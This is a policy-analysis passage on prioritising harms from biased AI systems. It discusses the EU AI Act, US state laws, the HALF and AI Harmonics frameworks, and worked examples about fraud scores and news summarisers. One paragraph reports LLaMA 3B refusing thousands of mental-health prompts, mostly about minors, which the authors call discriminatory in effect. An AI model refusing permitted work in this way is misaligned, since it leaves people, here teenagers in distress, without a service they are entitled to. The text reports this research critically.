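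*Article 7* of the European Union's Act also sets criteria for adding new uses to the list. The European Commission must consider how widely a system is used, how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group. It must also consider whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable or much less powerful than the institution, whether a human can override the system, and whether the law already offers redress. These criteria cover most of the features that follow from the argument about institutions, but they leave out feedback and whether many institutions share one system. The Commission could consider the earlier practice only indirectly. It must weigh a system's benefits, and a smaller gap than before might count as one.

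Reversibility is also a criterion, but it can barely distinguish between biased systems. Article 7 bars the Commission from treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and non-discrimination is a fundamental right. So a delayed interview and a lost home would both count as hard to reverse.

A use is either in Annex III or not, so the Act gives no order of priority within the list. Software that targets job advertisements has the same status as software that takes away someone's benefits. But the Act is harder to avoid than the American federal test, under which a system is "high-impact" only if its output is the principal basis for a decision. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. This is the better rule, given how often people follow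 biased advice. However, recitals to the European Union's amendment confirm that a provider can still avoid the high-risk class by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment and register the system.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed possible gaps in the list. About a fifth of the 547 people and organisations that responded to a consultation wanted to add or extend entries. Their suggestions included software that screens tenants, decides who can have a phone or electricity contract, prices car or home insurance, or collects debts. Some of these would rank high on the criteria above. If a tenant-screening service wrongly rejects someone, the next landlord they apply to may use the same service, and a home matters at least as much as most loans.

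The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and a third of those probably belonged to the high-risk areas. Some involved software that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud, a use the Commission thought Annex III probably covers already. By contrast, the entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud, so it would not cover a bank's fraud model that wrongly blocked one ethnic group's loan applications more often than those from other groups.

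The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, mainly because the high-risk rules had not started to apply, so nobody had experience of them. This is a fair reason to wait, but the incident data will not settle whether Annex III should change either. The database's cases come mostly from the news, so it is unlikely to include a statistical gap like the one at pymetrics.

### What American rules cover

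The United States has no general federal equivalent of Annex III. Federal agencies must label their own high-impact systems, and laws against discrimination in areas such as employment apply regardless of the technology a company uses, though the government has retreated from enforcing them against practices with unequal effects. State rules on AI bias already in force, including those of Illinois and California, mainly protect job applicants and workers. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers must also disclose whether AI was involved when they give official notice of layoffs, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). None of these measures helps a claimant whom a benefits office wrongly suspects of fraud.

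Colorado tried something closer to the European approach. In 2024 it passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that put duties on developers, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. The replacement is narrower and starts on January 1, 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day, but many systems may escape them because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

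Colorado's new AI law requires a bank to disclose that it uses AI in decisions about customers, show a rejected applicant all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). These rights help when a record is wrong, but they are less useful when the data are accurate and the model produces an unfair result from them. For example, the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs had correct figures for what their care had cost.

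The Colorado law's effect also depends on enforcement. The state's attorney general has said the office will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives companies nothing to plan around. He asks for a grace period of at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules instead. The companies' complaint about timing is reasonable, but a focus on intentional violations would miss unintentional bias. Mills also reports that enforcement was on hold in October, after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law.

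### HALF: weighting a model's bias by harm

Lawmakers sort uses into classes, while some researchers have tried to put numbers on them. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested language models in nine domains and gave more weight to those where bias does more damage:

- Severe, with a weight of 3: medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health assessment.
- Moderate, with a weight of 2: education, recommendations and translation.
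- Mild, with a weight of 1: news summaries and general chatbots.

The tiers are based on whether people can undo the harm, whether it falls on vulnerable groups, and how quickly it occurs. Recruitment is rated severe because rejected candidates often can't see or challenge the decision. Education is rated only moderate because a pupil meets many other teachers and tests. The nine domains do not include credit, welfare or policing.

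The framework used twelve datasets and eight models. For recruitment, the researchers took 500 pairs of a real job advertisement and an anonymised CV, and added a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer" to the CV. They then counted how often the added phrase changed the model's decision. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer in 9.1% of cases, and the smallest model, Meta's LLaMA 1B, in 37%. A model's final score is

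$$\text{HALF}(m) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d\, s_{m,d}}{\sum_d w_d}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dataset $d$ and $s_{m,d}$ is the model's fairness on it, from 0 to 1.

Mekky and colleagues say that the weights substantially change the order of the models, but their figures do not support this. Their table lists unweighted scores of 76.3 for Claude 4 and 60.3 for GPT-4.1, but the plain averages of the twelve dataset scores in the same table are 60.9 and 48.6. The paper's appendix gives no other definition of "unweighted". The unweighted column is probably a mistake, because for all eight models it matches the score on a single dataset, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes called BBQ.

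| Model | Printed as unweighted | BBQ alone, out of 100 | Plain average of 12 datasets | Harm-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 76 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 55 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 57 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 60 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 37 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 38 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
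| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 23 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

With the correct averages, weighting by harm only swaps two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, and GPT-4.1 comes fifth either way. Mekky and colleagues also report that weighting narrows the lead of closed models over open ones from 22.8 points to 10.8, but the correct unweighted lead is 9.5 points, so weighting widens it slightly.

It makes sense that the weights have a small effect, since half of the datasets already belong to the severe tier, which accounts for half of the plain average and two thirds of the weighted one. A domain's number of datasets also matters as much as its tier. General chatbots have two datasets, each with a weight of 1, and education has one with a weight of 2, so the two domains count equally even though the researchers consider bias in education worse.

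The fairness scores are also relative, so multiplying the mental health scores by 3 doesn't make them a measure of harm. On each dataset, a model whose bias equals the average of the eight gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation less biased gets 0.73. When the models are alike, small differences in bias can therefore change the scores a lot. On one mental health test, mentioning a person's sex, origin or age lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 2.4 points on average, and GPT-4.1 got a fairness score of 0.10. On the other, LLaMA 3B's accuracy fell by about 11 points, but it got 0.20.

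### Bias that does not carry over

*HALF* shows that a model's bias in one domain does not reliably predict its bias in another, which is its more useful result for setting priorities. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health tests. LLaMA 3B scored 0.87 on education and 0.16 on recommendations. The reasoning model o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering, was the fairest on the medical questions but one of the least fair on education. If this holds generally, testing a model in one domain is not enough to rank an institution's uses of it.

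Some of the unevenness comes from what the datasets measure. One of the two medical datasets tests whether hints in a question, such as an irrelevant recent case, mislead the model. Being misled this way is a serious fault in a medical tool, but it isn't a difference in how the tool treats groups. On the legal dataset, the LLaMA models scored well partly because their accuracy was low for everyone, which left little room for a gap. They were right 12% to 26% of the time, against 43% to 68% for the closed models, so a court would gain nothing by choosing them.

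Refusals explain some of the worst results. LLaMA 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts on the second mental health test, most often when the person was a minor. Mekky and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but add that its effect is discriminatory. In a service meant to identify people in distress, refusing these prompts would be a bias in the ordinary sense, because the service's purpose gives no reason to ignore teenagers.

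The researchers acknowledge that their tiers are partly subjective. They would move translation to the severe tier if the document were an asylum application or a patient's instructions. This is sensible, but it means that the weight depends on the deployment context, and the domain gives only a first guess at it.

### Ranking harms by who suffers them

*HALF* measures models before an institution uses them, whereas *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) starts from incidents that have already happened. It uses 816 annotations that experts added to cases in a public database in spring 2024. Each annotation records a type of harm, such as physical or financial, and the kind of people affected, such as workers, users or vulnerable groups.

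Vei and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how many times worse an injury is than a financial loss, so they use only the order of severity. They rank groups of people by how severe a harm to them would be, then calculate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how concentrated each type of harm is among the highest-ranked groups. By this measure, political and physical harms were the most urgent.

This method avoids inventing weights, but it also ignores the number of incidents. Suppose there are three ranked groups of people. A rare type of harm with 10 incidents, all affecting the top group, scores 0.83. A common type with 100 incidents, half affecting the top group and half the bottom one, scores 0.5. The common harm affected the top group five times as often but still ranks lower. Something like this may have happened in the real data. Harms to human rights and civil liberties, the category that would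 include discrimination, had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, yet the paper does not name them among the most urgent.

The schemes can now be compared on the eight criteria:

| Criterion | AI Act, Article 7 | US "high-impact" label | *HALF* | *AI Harmonics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Yes | No | No | No |
| Size of the gap | In general terms | No | Relative to other models | No |
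| Severity | Yes | Yes | In three tiers | By the group harmed |
| Reversibility | Yes, but strictly | No | Within the tiers | No |
| Avoiding or appealing | Yes | No | Within the tiers | No |
| Sharing between institutions | No | No | No | No |
| Feedback | No | No | No | No |
| Practice replaced | Possibly, as a benefit | No | No | No |

The bottom three features do the most to distinguish a bias in an institution from a bias in a single product. They are also the hardest to observe from inside one institution or model, which may be why these schemes leave them out.

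### A fraud score and a news summariser

An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. A benefits office runs its fraud score on 20,000 people from a minority group, with the 5-point gap described earlier, so it wrongly flags 1,000 more of them than it would with no gap. A news site has 2 million readers from the same group, and its summariser gives them a misleading summary 1 percentage point more often than it gives other readers. That affects 20,000 people. With the severe and mild weights from *HALF*, the harm is

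$$\text{Fraud score: } 20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 3 = 3{,}000 \qquad \text{Summariser: } 2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 20{,}000$$

The summariser ranks first by a wide margin. Mekky and colleagues did not intend this use of their weights, since they average scores and do not count people. But the calculation shows that a 3 to 1 ratio, taken literally, means three misleading summaries are as bad as one false accusation of fraud. The order changes only if a false accusation is more than 20 times as bad as a misleading summary. Most people would probably put the ratio far higher.

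It depends on what happens after the accusation, however. Suppose that a false flag is as bad as 10 misleading summaries if the office soon corrects it, and as bad as 500 if it never does. If the office corrects 90% of its mistakes, the average flag counts for

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 500 = 59$$

and the fraud score comes first, at 59,000 to 20,000. If it corrects 99%, the average falls to 14.9 and the summariser comes first. The two are equal when the office corrects about 98%. A good appeals process can therefore do more to lower a system's rank than a better model would. Halving the gap to 2.5 points while still correcting 90% of mistakes would leave the fraud score ahead, at 29,500.

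When several offices share one score, counting the people affected can understate the harm. Suppose five offices judge the same 20,000 people, and a 5-point gap at each office produces 1,000 extra flags, or 5,000 in total. If the offices use separate scores with unrelated errors, those flags fall on about 4,500 people, and practically nobody gets all five. If the offices share one score, the flags fall on only 1,000 people, who get five each. The shared score affects fewer people, but it does more harm if five flags at once are more than five times as bad as one. They may be, since a family might manage without one of its payments but lose its home without any of them.

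Bias in the summariser could become more serious in a similar way. *HALF* treats news summaries as mild partly because readers can check other sources. If most news sites bought the same summariser, those other sources would contain the same distortion.

Priorities should depend on the cost of fixing each problem as well as the harm it does. Suppose a year's budget could remove either 10% of the harm from the fraud score (5,900 units) or 90% of the harm from the summariser (18,000 units). The budget should then go to the summariser, even though the fraud score does more harm. Such estimates are uncertain, and an institution has an interest in claiming that its own problem is expensive to fix. The hospital software case suggests that they are still worth making, since changing what the model predicted removed most of the measured bias.

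### Total harm or the worst off

The example adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Suppose a benefits model causes 10 units of harm to each of 100 poor claimants, and a screening tool causes 5 units to each of 300 middle-class graduates. The totals are 1,000 and 1,500, so someone who wanted to reduce total harm would start with the graduates. Under the principle that Gabriel takes from Rawls, the claimants would come first because they are worse off.

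Part of this disagreement is about measurement. If harm were measured in pounds, the total would understate what the claimants lose, because losing £500 does more damage to someone without savings. Even a person who cares only about total harm would want to correct for that. The remaining moral question is whether a harm of the same size matters more when it falls on someone whose life is already going worse.

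There is a good case that it does, especially for public offices. The claimants have received less from the same institutions that are now treating them unfairly, and they have the least means to recover. But giving them absolute priority would have the odd result of sparing one claimant a day's delay before doing anything for 300 graduates who could not find work. A moderate view gives extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everyone else. In the example, the claimants come first if their harm counts for more than 1.5 times as much as the graduates'.

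The AI Act is closest to this moderate view, since it requires the Commission to consider both how many people are affected and how vulnerable they are. It doesn't specify how much extra weight vulnerability deserves. If the people ranking the groups put vulnerable groups at the top, *AI Harmonics* gives even more priority to the worst off, because the number of incidents then makes no difference.

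### Severe decisions and small, frequent effects

One might also doubt that 20,000 misleading summaries add up to a serious harm. If each causes one reader a moment's irritation, no reader has a complaint nearly as serious as that of a family accused of fraud. It would be strange to put the readers first because there are more of them. On this view, an institution should deal with the worst individual harms first and consider how many people are affected only when choosing between harms of similar severity.

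Some small harms accumulate, which is a problem for any ranking method that doesn't add them up. It matters a great deal whether 20,000 errors reach 20,000 people once or 200 people a hundred times each. If an AI assistant slightly garbled everything a person wrote to a landlord, a clinic and an employer, the damage over a year could exceed that of one bad decision. So it is better to add up the errors each person experiences before comparing people with one another.

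*HALF* describes the harm from biased recommendations as cumulative when it explains its moderate tier. But its tests examine one output at a time, so they can't detect accumulation. Court cases and incident databases have the same limitation, because few people sue or contact a journalist over a slightly worse translation. The evidence therefore probably overstates the share of harm that comes from severe single decisions. To correct for this, researchers would need records of the same people across many uses, but few such records exist outside the companies that run the systems.

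### Documented bias and more speculative concerns

Work on bias also competes for attention with other concerns about AI. In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) argue that AI ethics devotes too much effort to whether future machines might deserve rights, while biased systems are already harming people in hiring, policing and the courts. They accept that the question about machines is legitimate but think it should come later. They also argue that anyone who wants to be cautious about harming machines that might have feelings should be at least as cautious about harms to people that researchers have already measured.

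They support the claim with counts of publications, grants and policy documents:

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars seem to write about as much on one subject as on the other, but research on bias has three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides read this as a mismatch between what scholars discuss and what institutions act on. The more natural reading is that funders and governments already put bias first, as Karthikeyan and Boudourides want. The counts are also hard to reconcile with their claim that work on bias remains comparatively underfunded because speculative ethics attracts the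 resources.

The comparison is also narrow because robot rights are only one of the more speculative concerns about AI. The counts do not cover research on whether advanced systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, which more often competes for money and political attention.

People who work on such risks can reply that waiting for documented harm means acting too late, since some harms would be too large to learn from afterwards. They can also point out that a one in a thousand chance of injuring 50 million people has the same expected number of victims as the certainty of injuring 50,000. Those who put documented bias first can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, and that this reasoning could justify neglecting any real person if the imagined disaster were large enough. That objection is strongest when the estimate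 is little more than a guess. It weakens as researchers find ways to test directly for dangerous abilities, and estimates of bias are uncertain too.

Some measures would help with both kinds of work, such as testing a system before release, recording its failures and letting outsiders inspect it. Many institutions also don't have to choose between the two. An employment regulator has no power over robot rights or weapons research, and a benefits office can check its fraud score regardless of what philosophers study. A general research funder does have to choose, and would need to know what one more grant could achieve in each field. It can't learn that from counts of past papers and grants.
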